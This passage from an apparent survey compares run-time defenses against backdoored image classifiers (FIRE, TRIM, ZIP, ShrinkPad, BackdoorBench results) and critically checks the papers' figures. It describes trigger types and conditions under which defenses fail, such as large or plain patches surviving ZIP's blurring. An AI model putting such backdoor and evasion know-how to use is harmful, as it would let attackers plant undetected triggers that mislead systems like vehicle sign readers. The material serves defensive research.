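| Blended | 93.57% | 92.97% | 90.18% | 78.83% | 67.64% | 50.55% |
| WaNet | 91.19% | 13.33% | 7.30% | 89.69% | 87.42% | 59.96% |
| Input-Aware | 91.28% | 2.66% | 4.24% | 8.84% | 22.36% | 88.13% |

The differences make sense given how the triggers work. Blended adds the same faint picture to every image, which a convolution turns into a nearly constant shift. A warp moves edges, which are in different places in each image, so it causes no common shift until the network has turned the pixels into more general features. Input-Aware uses a different pattern for each image, and these patterns have a similar effect only deep in the network.

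Repair worked best at layer 2 for WaNet in all three settings, and at layer 4 for Input-Aware. It brought poisoned accuracy within 1 percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 combinations of attack and setting, although Ahlers and colleagues write "over half". The largest gap was for Input-Aware on GTSRB, where repair at the best layer gave 84.10% poisoned accuracy, compared with 97.51% clean accuracy.

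Ahlers and colleagues conclude that repair works best at the earliest layer where the shift is stable, before the network has discarded much of the image's content. This is compatible with the tests of the in-flight defense, where moving to an earlier layer made the true class harder to recover, because that defense predicts the class directly from the layer. FIRE passes the corrected representation to the rest of the network, which can still extract the information needed to classify the image.

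### Estimating the shift without knowing the trigger

In deployment, the defender doesn't have the same image with and without the trigger, so FIRE combines two estimates. The first is the difference between the average representation of the flagged images so far, P, and the average for the clean images, C. With enough images, the differences between individual objects should mostly average out.

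The second estimate uses altered copies of the flagged images, made by blurring them and changing their colors. FIRE assumes that this damages the trigger more than the object, so the difference between an image and its altered copy should consist largely of the trigger's effect. If A is the average representation of the altered copies, the combined estimate is

b = λ·(P − C) + (1 − λ)·(P − A),

with λ set to 0.5 in the main tests.

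The estimate is poor at first. When only one flagged image x has arrived, P is simply h(x), and the corrected representation becomes

h(x) − b = λ·C + (1 − λ)·A.

With λ at 0.5, FIRE replaces the image's representation with the midpoint between the average clean image's representation, C, and that of the image's own blurred copy. At this stage, FIRE has not yet learned a general trigger direction. If it used only the first estimate (λ = 1), the result would be C for any image, so the first flagged image would always get the same label. In one test of that version, C belonged to the target class, and poisoned accuracy on the first input was zero.

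A defender also doesn't know which layer suits the attack, so FIRE tries the layers in order for each flagged image, starting with the earliest. At each layer, it updates the estimate, subtracts it and runs the rest of the network. If the predicted label changes, FIRE returns the new label and stops. If the label doesn't change at any layer, FIRE keeps the original prediction.

A changed label may still be wrong. Suppose WaNet makes the network classify a cat as a horse. If the subtraction at layer 0 changes the label to "ship", FIRE returns "ship", even if layer 2 would have given "cat".

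### From the first flagged input to the tenth

Ahlers and colleagues tested FIRE on streams of triggered images in the same 21 combinations of attack and setting, using 100 clean images. The table gives poisoned accuracy on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18. Besides the attacks above, they tested Blind, which tampers with the code that computes the training loss; Bpp, which reduces the number of colors; and FTrojan, which hides the trigger in the image's frequencies.

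| Attack | No defense | ShrinkPad | ZIP | FIRE, first input | FIRE, tenth input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5.27% | 67.43% | 27.19% | 22.56% | 86.22% |
| Blended | 0.18% | 33.82% | 45.00% | 25.44% | 64.00% |
| Blind | 0.40% | 26.94% | 0.55% | 3.78% | 69.78% |
| Bpp | 0.39% | 75.86% | 63.24% | 29.44% | 78.22% |
| FTrojan | 0.00% | 78.89% | 61.02% | 29.44% | 67.67% |
| Input-Aware | 2.54% | 62.41% | 40.23% | 24.56% | 72.11% |
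| WaNet | 3.90% | 65.63% | 33.63% | 17.56% | 71.44% |

FIRE beat ZIP in 9 of the 21 combinations at the first flagged input and in all 21 by the tenth. It was also much faster, taking 11 to 27 milliseconds per image on an A100 graphics card after about a quarter of a second of preparation, compared with about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per image for ZIP. A car traveling at 50 km/h covers less than 40 centimeters while FIRE processes an image, and about 20 meters while ZIP does.

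However, ZIP's average poisoned accuracy in the table is about 39%, much lower than the 72% or so it averaged in two earlier comparisons on CIFAR-10 with different attacks and networks. FIRE's average at the tenth input is 72.78%, close to ZIP's earlier results, so FIRE's advantage in speed is much better established than its advantage in accuracy.

ShrinkPad took only 3 to 5 milliseconds per image and beat FIRE on the first flagged input for all seven attacks in the table. By the tenth input, FIRE was ahead in 19 of the 21 combinations, and both exceptions involved FTrojan. ShrinkPad's early lead still matters because a vehicle may encounter only a few triggered signs, and the attacker may need it to misread only one.

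Ahlers and colleagues also combined the two methods by using ShrinkPad to make the altered copies and leaving out the clean average (λ = 0). The formula for the first input then reduces to A, the representation of the image after ShrinkPad. Accuracy on the first input therefore matched ShrinkPad's, and it improved with further inputs for six of the seven attacks.

More flagged images didn't always help. On GTSRB, poisoned accuracy fell between the first and tenth flagged inputs for three attacks: from 85.28% to 82.66% for Bpp, from 79.16% to 76.37% for FTrojan, and from 71.20% to 61.89% for Input-Aware. One possible reason is that the first correction uses a blurred copy of the image itself, and traffic signs remain recognizable after blurring. Later corrections use averages over other images, which may fit a particular sign less well.

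Even with ten images, FIRE could fall far short of what subtraction can achieve when the defender knows the trigger and the best layer. Against WaNet on GTSRB, poisoned accuracy was 42.32% at the tenth input, compared with 96.14% in the layer study. FIRE's estimate of the shift may still have been inaccurate, or FIRE may have stopped at too early a layer.

Clean images were less of a constraint. For most attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy leveled off once the defender had about ten of them.

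### What happens when the detector is wrong

The main tests assume that every flagged image has a trigger. Ahlers and colleagues also mixed clean images into the flagged stream on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18. With 10% clean images, average poisoned accuracy at the tenth input fell by 1.22 points, and with 20% it fell by 4.25. The effect varied between attacks; with 20%, accuracy fell by 12.44 points for WaNet but rose by 5.67 for Blended.

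Clean images among those flagged make the estimated shift smaller. If a share q of flagged images is clean, the difference between the flagged and clean averages is on average 1 − q times what it should be. With 20% clean images, FIRE subtracts about 80% of that part of the shift. The improvement against Blended suggests that subtracting the full estimate was too much for that attack.

In practice, the share of clean images among those flagged could be much higher. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a trigger, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of clean images. Out of a million images, it would flag 900 triggered ones and 9,990 clean ones, so about 92% of the flagged images would be clean. The difference between the averages would be only about 8% of the true shift. To keep the clean share down to 20%, as in the tests, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean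 image in 4,400.

FIRE can also cause errors on clean images that were wrongly flagged. Ahlers and colleagues report only poisoned accuracy for the mixed streams, not accuracy on the clean images in them. Changing the prediction for a triggered image with the target label at least removes the label the attacker chose. But if the network classified a clean image correctly, any change is an error, and FIRE tries up to five layers until the prediction changes. If each layer had an independent 10% chance of changing the label, FIRE would change about 41% of these correct labels.

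This happened with the Blind attack on GTSRB. The network had not trained properly, and it correctly classified 41.23% of triggered images without a defense. At the first flagged input, FIRE lowered that accuracy to 21.88%, so it must have made many correct predictions wrong. By the tenth flagged input, accuracy had risen to 49.01%, which suggests that the damage is greatest while the estimate is still poor.

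Clean images of the target class may be at particular risk of misclassification because, as Karayalçin and colleagues note, subtracting the shift in a late layer might stop the network from ever predicting that class. SCALE-UP also flagged these images more often than other clean images in tests with BadNets on CIFAR-10.

In the example with a million images, FIRE would correct about 730 triggered images if it performed as well as it did at the tenth input against BadNets on CIFAR-10. It would then raise overall accuracy only if it caused fewer than 730 errors on the 9,990 wrongly flagged clean images, or about 7 per 100. FIRE would probably correct fewer triggered images when most flagged images are clean, which would lower this limit on errors.

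One of FIRE's variants might be less harmful to clean images. Instead of subtracting the same shift from every image, it removes only as much of the trigger direction as the image contains:

h(x) − [((h(x) − C) · b) / ‖b‖²] · b.

An ordinary clean image should differ little from the clean average along this direction, so it would hardly move. In tests on triggered images, this version did better than plain subtraction against BadNets, FTrojan and Blended, but worse against Input-Aware and WaNet. Ahlers and colleagues did not measure its effect on clean images.

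## TRIM: testing image regions one by one through queries alone

TTBD and FIRE both need access to the network's activations, which a customer of an online classification service doesn't have. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM (Trigger Removal by Identifying Manipulated Regions), a defense for such customers that uses only predicted labels and requires no clean images. TRIM divides the incoming image into regions, replaces one region at a time and checks whether the label changes.

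### How TRIM searches an image

The defender first runs the image through the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines objects and parts of objects as masks, without naming them. TRIM drops very small masks and masks that lie mostly inside another one, then merges the remaining masks that overlap heavily. CIFAR-10 images are too small for this, so the defender enlarges them from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels. Even then, each image has only about four regions, compared with about 52 on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with images of 256 × 256 pixels.

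TRIM excludes any region that covers more than 25% of the image, on the assumption that it is the main object or the background. It fills in each remaining region i with new content, which gives an altered image x̃ᵢ, and calculates

dᵢ = 1 if f(x̃ᵢ) ≠ f(x), and 0 otherwise,

where f(x) is the classifier's label for the original image. TRIM flags the region if dᵢ is 1.

For large images, the new content comes from Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that invents something plausible to fit the surroundings. For small ones, TRIM uses the Telea algorithm, an older and much faster method that gives each missing pixel p a weighted average of the known pixels q around it:

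x̃(p) = Σ w(p, q)·x(q) / Σ w(p, q).

After testing every region, TRIM returns to the original image and fills in all the flagged regions together. The classifier's label for the filled-in image is the final answer. An image with 50 candidate regions and at least one flag therefore takes 52 queries.

To save work on later images, TRIM keeps a cache of the regions it has already tested. A separate network, ResNet-18, turns each region into a feature vector z, and TRIM measures the similarity of two regions as

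exp(−γ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²),

where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical regions score 1. If a new region scores above 0.9 against a cached one, TRIM reuses the earlier verdict and skips both the filling and the query.

### Why a changed label can detect and repair at once

In one of the paper's examples, a small patch makes a backdoored network classify a stop sign as "turn left". TRIM fills in the four letters and two sections of the pole, one at a time, and the label stays "turn left" because the patch is still present. When TRIM fills in the patch, the label changes to "stop sign". That query shows which region was responsible and also gives the true label, because the rest of the sign is intact.

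But a changed label doesn't prove that the region contained a trigger. Filling in a digit on a clean speed-limit sign could change the label too. The stop-sign example doesn't test this, because the patch kept the label fixed whatever happened to the letters. In NEO, Udeshi and colleagues distinguished triggers from ordinary features by pasting the suspicious pixels into clean images. TRIM has no clean images, so it relies mainly on size. Size may not be enough, because SAM can divide an object into parts, and a digit or a dog's head may cover far less than 25% of the picture.

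This makes TRIM's false alarms more harmful than AntidoteRT's. TRIM flags a clean image only if filling in a region changes the label, or if the region resembles a cached one whose filling changed a label before. If the original label was correct, the new one is usually wrong. On a CIFAR-10 network with the Input-Aware backdoor, TRIM wrongly flagged 5.06% of clean images and clean accuracy fell by 4.53 points, so about nine in ten false alarms turned a correct label into a wrong one.

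TRIM can also miss triggers. If an image has two triggers for the same label and either is enough to produce it, filling in just one doesn't change the prediction. TTBD had the same problem with redundant neurons. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that a dominant trigger can hide a weaker one, but hope the cache will help, because once TRIM has stored the dominant trigger, it can focus on the other regions in later images.

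In their test with two triggers on CIFAR-10, attack success still fell from 91.56% to 3.45%. It isn't clear how, because the main text describes filling in all flagged regions together, while the appendix describes a single pass that removes only the first trigger found. In the appendix's examples, the two triggers lead to different wrong labels, so after one is removed, the other could still cause its own wrong label. If the test counted only the first trigger's label as a success, it would count such an image as a defeated attack.

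### Attack success and clean accuracy

The main comparison uses ResNet-50 networks with 10% of their training data poisoned. It covers five attacks: BadNets, Blended, a simulated physical patch, a clean-label attack, and Dynamic, whose trigger varies in appearance or position. The table shows averages over the five. ShrinkPad and ZIP purify every image, and FLARE is discussed below.

| Defense | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | ImageNet-10: clean accuracy | ImageNet-10: attack success |
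|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.89% | 97.94% | 81.58% | 78.45% |
| ShrinkPad | 73.34% | 8.82% | 62.99% | 38.39% |
| ZIP | 80.19% | 35.23% | 61.49% | 42.61% |
| FLARE | 70.42% | 18.62% | 60.20% | 13.52% |
| TRIM | 85.83% | 3.77% | 76.81% | 5.06% |

TRIM had the lowest average attack success and the highest clean accuracy of the four defenses, and its results varied little over five runs. It still lost 6.1 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on ImageNet-10. The calculation used for TTBD assumes that repaired triggered images are as easy to classify as clean ones. By that calculation, TRIM would raise overall accuracy only if triggered images made up more than about 6.6% of the stream on CIFAR-10, or 5.8% on ImageNet-10.

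On GTSRB, clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points for the network with a BadNets backdoor, 7.0 for the one with a Blended backdoor and 9.2 for the one with the physical patch. For the physical-patch network, the break-even share would be about 9.5%.

These estimates have to assume a value for poisoned accuracy because the paper's tables give only attack success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do plot "purified accuracy" for four attacks, in a chart that also shows "detection accuracy", which they don't define. For the physical patch, detection accuracy ranged from about 80% to 94%, while attack success stayed between 4.4% and 5.3%. Detection accuracy must therefore measure something other than the share of triggered images that TRIM flags, perhaps whether TRIM found the right region. Otherwise, up to a fifth of the triggered images would have gone through unaltered, and most of those should still have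 fooled the network, raising attack success well above 5.3%.

TRIM also reduced the success rate of attacks using triggers made of separate pieces, from 88.21% to 2.03% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-10, it reduced the success rate of the VSSC attack from 91.61% to 5.13%. VSSC uses visible semantic triggers that differ from image to image, and TRIM may handle these well because it begins by outlining objects.

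The Input-Aware attack of Nguyen and Tran was the hardest to counter, with its success rate falling from 98.12% to 16.34%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest this is because triggers made for a single image rarely match anything in the cache and are harder to isolate. The first reason can't explain much, since TRIM tests any region that isn't in the cache. The second is more convincing. According to *Mask and Restore*, these triggers are irregular colored curves and shapes, often broken into fragments, and SAM may not separate them from the objects beneath. The 2024 survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* adds that the changes are usually small and local but can affect the image as a whole.

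The appendix also applies TRIM to pictures in which written words mislead the classifier, such as a hat with the word "bicycle" on it. TRIM removed the words and restored the correct labels in the examples shown. These cases involve no backdoor, but TRIM's test looks for any small region that controls the prediction, whatever the cause.

### Choosing the largest region to test

The 25% limit comes from a test of ten limits between 10% and 100% of the image. The artifact ratio in the table is the share of clean images on which TRIM left visible damage.

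| Largest region allowed | CIFAR-10: artifact ratio | CIFAR-10: attack success | ImageNet-10: artifact ratio | ImageNet-10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30% | 7.5% | 0.60% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 2.77% | 2.1% | 1.00% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 3.18% | 2.0% | 1.60% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 3.75% | 4.8% | 2.70% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 5.00% | 8.5% | 4.50% | 10.6% |

Attack success was lowest with limits of 20% and 30%, so Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose a value between them and used it for every attack. A strict limit can exclude the region that contains the trigger. This may happen even with a tiny trigger if SAM groups it with its surroundings, which seems likely on CIFAR-10, where an image has only about four regions.

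It is less obvious why attack success rises again when TRIM tests larger regions. TRIM may then flag the main object as well as the trigger and fill in both. Without the object, the classifier would be close to guessing, and with ten classes about a tenth of its guesses would land on the target label. The 8.5% and 10.6% in the last row fit this explanation.

The artifact ratio is a poor measure of the harm to clean images. Near the chosen limit, it was about 3% on CIFAR-10 and between 1% and 1.6% on ImageNet-10, well below the losses of clean accuracy in the main comparison. A region can look natural after filling but no longer contain what the classifier needed.

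A second set of tests did measure clean accuracy, on part of ImageNet-10 with a patch of 24 × 24 pixels. It varied the segmentation ratio, which the paper describes as the proportion of candidate regions selected for purification. Clean accuracy was 79.11% without a defense. With TRIM, it was 78.5% at a ratio of 0.15, 62.0% at 0.35 and 38.2% at 0.50. Attack success changed much less, rising from 3.6% to 12.1%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy conclude that the method is robust over a wide range of settings, but a ratio of 0.50 cut clean accuracy by more than half.

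### What the cache saves and what it risks

The cache becomes more useful as TRIM processes more images. After 100 images, TRIM still had to fill in 37.12% of candidate regions on CIFAR-10 and 75.78% on ImageNet-10. After 1,000, the shares were 10.23% and 27.66%. ImageNet-10 probably benefits less because its pictures are more varied.

Reusing a verdict assumes that a region matters equally in every image where something similar appears. That is reasonable for a fixed sticker, but not for parts of ordinary objects. If filling in a wheel once changed the label of a clean truck image, TRIM would store the wheel as a trigger and could then erase similar wheels from later truck images without testing them.

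Tests on part of ImageNet-10 suggest that false verdicts do spread through the cache. Lowering the similarity threshold makes TRIM treat less similar regions as the same, and clean accuracy fell steeply as the threshold dropped. It was 73.1% at a threshold of 0.95, 62.0% at 0.90 (the value used in the main experiments), 46.2% at 0.85 and 24.9% at 0.80. These tests seem to have used a segmentation ratio of 0.35, which was already harmful, so the loss at 0.90 may be smaller under better settings.

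### How long it takes

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy timed each component on ImageNet-10-sized images with a single graphics card.

| Step | High-quality version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the image | SAM, 0.53 seconds | MobileSAM, 0.022 seconds |
| Filling in | Stable Diffusion, 5.87 seconds | Telea algorithm, 0.020 seconds |
| One query to the classifier | ResNet-50, 0.04 seconds | ResNet-18, 0.02 seconds |

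The text gives 5.87 seconds as the time for one reconstruction. At that speed, testing 52 regions would take about five minutes, but the area-limit study reports a little over seven seconds for all the regions in an image, or about 0.14 seconds each. The cache can't account for the difference, because even after 1,000 images it would leave about 14 regions to fill in, which would take more than 80 seconds. The figures agree better if 5.87 seconds is the time for a whole image, with many regions processed together.

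Even seven seconds is too long for a vehicle, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 100 meters in that time. The fast components would help, but filling in and classifying 52 regions one after another would still take two to three seconds before the cache has filled up. The paper doesn't report how well TRIM repairs ImageNet-10 images with the fast components, so the loss of quality is unknown. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe TRIM as "deployment-tunable" rather than real-time.

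### Results that don't fit together

Without a defense, the Dynamic attack succeeded on only 10.46% of ImageNet-10 images, about what random guessing would produce with ten classes, so TRIM's reduction to 5.90% is little evidence that it stops this attack. Excluding the attack would strengthen TRIM's overall result on ImageNet-10, where average attack success would fall from 95.45% without a defense to 4.85% with TRIM.

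The results for Blended are more puzzling. TRIM reportedly reduced attack success from 100% to 6.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.97% to 6.12% on ImageNet-10, but the usual version of this attack lays a faint picture over the whole image. Filling in a region that covers at most a quarter of the image leaves at least three quarters of that overlay in place. TRIM might still break the attack if the backdoor needed almost the entire overlay. Filling in any one of several regions would then change the label, but filling in all of them would also erase much of the object.

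The most likely explanation is that the trigger was small. The caption of the main comparison describes its triggers as 3 × 3 pixels, which would make Blended a faint patch. *Mask and Restore* uses the name for an almost invisible patch of noise in the lower right corner. If TRIM's tests also used a small patch, they don't show that it can remove an overlay that covers a whole image.

However, the caption can hardly be right for ImageNet-10, because a 3 × 3 patch has nine pixels and the smallest minimum region size in the paper's tests was 32. TRIM would have discarded the trigger before testing it, unless SAM had included it in a larger region. The problem doesn't arise on CIFAR-10, because enlarging the image makes the patch 21 × 21 pixels.

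The results for untargeted attacks, where the attacker wants any wrong label and every error counts as a success, are also puzzling. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, attack success after TRIM was 2.32%, which, taken literally, means the classifier got 97.68% of purified triggered images right. But it got only 76.15% of clean images right with TRIM, and 89.45% without any defense. Removing a trigger should not make images easier to classify than they were before the attacker added it. Februus and BDMAE sometimes left triggered images slightly easier to classify than clean ones, but the gap here is much larger, at more than 21 points. The Blended and physical-patch results have the same problem.

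Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy may have counted errors only among images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. That would explain how the 97.68% figure could exceed 89.45%, but not why TRIM would damage so many clean images and so few triggered ones. They may also have counted an attack as successful only if the wrong label remained after purification. An image that went from one wrong label to another would then count as a success for the defense. Either way, 97.68% is not a reliable estimate of TRIM's repair rate.

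In a test with larger triggers of 7 × 7 pixels, TRIM reduced average attack success to 1.07%. For BadNets, clean accuracy supposedly rose from 82.31% without a defense to 87.20% with TRIM, although TRIM doesn't change the network. FLARE's clean accuracy against BadNets in the main comparison is also 82.31%, so the no-defense figure could be a copying error.

### The choice of competitors

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy list FLARE among defenses that work on incoming images, but its title in their reference list is *Towards universal dataset purification against backdoor attacks*. Dataset purification removes poisoned samples from a training set, and a customer with only query access doesn't have the training set. The paper doesn't explain how FLARE was adapted to classify single images at run time. FLARE's clean accuracy of 16.33% against the physical patch on ImageNet-10 may reflect the adaptation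 more than FLARE itself, so TRIM's lead over it is not good evidence for TRIM.

ZIP is a fairer comparison, but it did far worse here than in its developers' tests on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Attack success averaged 42.61%, compared with 8.94% in those tests, and clean accuracy fell by 20 points rather than 3. The attacks differed, but the larger loss on clean images suggests that ZIP's settings did not suit these networks well.

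TRIM's comparison leaves out the method most similar to it, BDMAE from *Mask and Restore*, which also works from labels alone and refills only the suspicious parts of an image. Against patches on CIFAR-10, BDMAE lost only 0.6 points of clean accuracy, compared with 4.1 for TRIM against BadNets. The two performed similarly against Input-Aware, where BDMAE left attack success at 10.5% or 13.0%, depending on the size of its autoencoder. In the same test, ShrinkPad with strong padding did better than either, at 7.1%, but in TRIM's comparison ShrinkPad left attack success at 47.30%. Because ShrinkPad's results differ so much between the two comparisons, we can't tell from the published numbers whether TRIM's outlined regions work better than BDMAE's fixed grid.

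## What shared benchmarks and adaptive attackers show

Results for some other defenses, like those for ShrinkPad, vary from one paper to the next. A shared benchmark should prevent this by running every attack and defense with the same code and settings. *BackdoorBench*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, does this for 20 attacks and 32 defenses, compared with 8 and 14 in TrojanZoo. However, BackdoorBench includes few run-time defenses, so most of the evidence on those still comes from teams testing their own methods.

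### What BackdoorBench covers

The main comparison sets 12 attacks against 16 defenses at five poisoning ratios (the share of the training set that the attacker poisons), from 0.1% to 10%. It uses four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet) and four networks (PreActResNet18, VGG19, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-tiny, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16). Covering every combination would take 15,360 tests. The developers report 11,492, so about a quarter seem to be missing.

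Only six of the 32 defenses work at run time. Five are detectors: STRIP, TeCo, SCALE-UP, SentiNet and FREAK, which looks for triggers in an image's frequencies. The other, NAB, tries to recover the correct label, but the developers also list it among training-stage defenses. The benchmark includes none of the run-time repair methods described so far, from NEO to TRIM.

### A score that hides bad repairs

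BackdoorBench measures poisoned accuracy, which it calls robust accuracy, and combines the usual metrics into two scores. With all values as fractions, and any negative change counted as zero, they are

defense effectiveness rate = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

robust improvement rate = (rise in poisoned accuracy − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5 on both. The two scores can differ widely for the same defense, as in the table, which applies the formulas to tests of PhysicalBA on GTSRB by Yu, Meerza and colleagues.

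| Defense | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Poisoned accuracy | Effectiveness | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.88% | 100% | 5.7% | – | – |
| DataElixir | 94.31% | 1.18% | 39.14% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| SemPurify | 93.73% | 0.26% | 93.01% | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The two defenses are tied on effectiveness, but with DataElixir, about 60% of the triggered signs received a label that was neither the true one nor the attacker's target. Purification stopped the patch from working but also distorted the sign, so the network assigned it to another of the 43 classes. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal this damage because DataElixir doesn't alter images that its detector classifies as clean.

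In BackdoorBench's own results, attack success and poisoned accuracy add up to nearly 100% when the triggered images that a defense saves from the target label mostly get their true label back. A lower sum means that more triggered images get some other wrong label. With PreActResNet18 and 5% poisoning, the sums were closest to 100% on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), followed by GTSRB (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). BackdoorBench concludes that having more classes to choose from makes repair harder.

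Ordinary classification errors must explain part of the pattern. A PreActResNet18 without a backdoor classifies only 70.97% of CIFAR-100 images and 57.81% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly, so even a perfect repair would leave many wrong labels. The comparison between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB is better evidence for the developers' explanation, because repair fell further short on GTSRB even though the clean network is more accurate there (98.11%, compared with 93.65% on CIFAR-10).

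The choice of network also limits what a repair can achieve. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy without a backdoor ranges from 44.94% for VGG19 to 76.98% for ViT-B/16. A repair that restored every prediction to what it would have been without the trigger would therefore have a poisoned accuracy about 32 points higher on ViT-B/16 than on VGG19.

Most defenses in the benchmark did well against BadNets, but Blended was hard to defend against on all four data sets. Most also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three data sets with fewer classes. A defense tested mainly against BadNets on CIFAR-10 has therefore been tested under some of the easiest conditions.

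### More poison can make a backdoor easier to remove

A higher poisoning ratio generally makes the trigger work more often in a network without a defense. BackdoorBench's tests on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18 show that once a defense is applied, the effect of the poisoning ratio depends on how the defense works.

Methods that filter the training data, such as Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, generally left a stronger backdoor as the poisoning ratio rose, probably because they missed more poisoned samples. For four methods that retrain the network on a small clean set, including Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning, attack success rose and then fell sharply as the ratio increased.

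The developers examined this drop using a clean-label attack. At 5% poisoning, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean retraining images correctly, so retraining had few errors to correct and changed the weights little. At 10%, the network classified only 92% correctly, and retraining changed the neurons' activations much more, which weakened the backdoor. A defense tested only at 10% might therefore look better than it would against an attacker who poisons less of the data.

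Chance also matters more when the attacker poisons few images. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, attack success depended noticeably on which images the attacker chose, while at 10% most selection methods worked about equally well. A single run at a low ratio is therefore weak evidence for or against a defense.

These curves come from defenses that act on the training data or the network, so they may not apply to run-time methods. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested TRIM at ratios between 5% and 20%, and attack success stayed below 6%. They did not test lower ratios, where an attacker is harder to notice.

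### One defense, three sets of scores

ZIP's results against BadNets on CIFAR-10 show how hard it is to compare numbers from separate papers.

| Test | Classifier | Patch | Poisoning ratio | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlers and colleagues | PreActResNet18 | BackdoorBench default | 10% | – | – | 27.19% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | ResNet-50 | 3 × 3 pixels | 10% | 78.84% | 5.56% | – |
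| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | ResNet-50 | 7 × 7 pixels | 10% | 76.90% | 39.12% | – |
| Yu, Meerza and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 2 × 2 pixels, random colors | 5% | 82.55% | 0.90% | 82.13% |

A poisoned accuracy of 27.19% and an attack success rate of 5.56% are compatible, but the same network is unlikely to have produced both here. About two thirds of the triggered images would have to get a wrong label other than the target. With the 3 × 3 patch, the classifier still recognized 78.84% of clean images after purification. The patch hides little of the object, so poisoned accuracy should be almost as high once ZIP has disabled the trigger. Yu, Meerza and colleagues measured both clean and poisoned accuracy and found them less than half a point apart.

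In the tests by Ahlers and colleagues, ZIP more likely failed to disable the patch than made the images unrecognizable. Its poisoned accuracy against Bpp was 63.24% with the same type of network and the same data set, so purification left most images recognizable. *Lite-BD* also reports that BadNets still worked on every triggered image after ZIP.

A smaller difference is in which images the teams count toward poisoned accuracy. Yu, Meerza and colleagues report 100% attack success and 10% poisoned accuracy without a defense, which is possible only if poisoned accuracy includes images that already belong to the target class. Leaving those images out would lower ZIP's poisoned accuracy of 82.13% by at most about two points.

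The depth of the network doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Ahlers and colleagues repeated their test with PreActResNet34, and ZIP's poisoned accuracy against BadNets was 24.80%, close to the first result. (Depth can matter for other triggers. Against WaNet, the figure fell from 33.63% to 12.46%.)

The patch itself is a more plausible cause. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy enlarged the patch from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels, attack success after ZIP rose from 5.56% to 39.12%. ZIP removes patterns finer than its blur, so a large or plain patch is more likely to survive, while a 2 × 2 patch of random colors is close to the easiest kind to remove.

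ZIP's settings may affect its results as much as the patch does. Two of the teams also tested ZIP against Blended on 256 × 256-pixel images from ten ImageNet classes, this time using the same metric. After purification, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported 88.12% attack success and 63.15% clean accuracy, while Yu, Meerza and colleagues reported 4.58% and 81.55%. The difference in clean accuracy suggests that the two versions of ZIP changed the images in different ways.

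Even the ranking of two defenses can depend on who tests them. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Yu, Meerza and colleagues found that ZIP had higher poisoned accuracy than ShrinkPad in all ten combinations of attack and data set. Ahlers and colleagues tested both defenses on the same data sets and found that ShrinkPad did better in 17 of 21 combinations.

Yu, Meerza and colleagues compared six defenses under one protocol, which is the closest thing to a common test of run-time repair. The comparison isn't independent, because they also designed SemPurify, which did best on average. In each of the other two comparisons, the team's own method also did best overall.

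The averages in the common test hide large differences between triggers. BDMAE reached a poisoned accuracy of 97.72% against BadNets on GTSRB, almost five points above SemPurify, but only 1.77% against a faint cartoon picture over the whole sign. BDMAE therefore suits a defender who expects stickers, but only if they can rule out overlays.

### STRIP's zero on GTSRB

STRIP also produced very different results across studies, detecting every triggered GTSRB sign in tests by Gao and colleagues but none in tests by Usman and colleagues.

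The number of false alarms on GTSRB suggests that STRIP's threshold was badly placed. Usman and colleagues tested it on half of the clean GTSRB test images, or about 6,300. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate should have flagged around 63 of them, but STRIP flagged none. On CIFAR-10, it flagged some clean images and caught most of the triggered ones.

A detection rate without a matched false positive rate can therefore make a working detector look useless. AUROC would avoid the problem, but Usman and colleagues did not report it.

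### Physical triggers and larger models

A sticker on a real sign varies in apparent size, angle and brightness from one photograph to the next. A survey by Abbasi and colleagues describes studies that used sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes as triggers. These objects often worked very well, but their success depended on placement, viewpoint and image quality.

Tests of run-time repair mostly simulate these conditions on a computer. PhysicalBA, for example, uses digital patches and transforms the images during training. The table shows attack success in the tests by Yu, Meerza and colleagues.

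| Defense | CIFAR-10: BadNets | CIFAR-10: PhysicalBA | Imagenette: BadNets | Imagenette: PhysicalBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 97.13% | 69.09% |
| ShrinkPad | 2.85% | 91.14% | 1.07% | 85.26% |
| BDMAE | 0.66% | 16.14% | 1.64% | 20.54% |
| ZIP | 0.90% | 0.80% | 2.80% | 7.67% |
| DataElixir | 0.96% | 1.02% | 0.93% | 46.23% |
| SampDetox | 1.04% | 1.06% | 0.96% | 31.13% |
| SemPurify | 0.90% | 0.11% | 0.99% | 7.33% |

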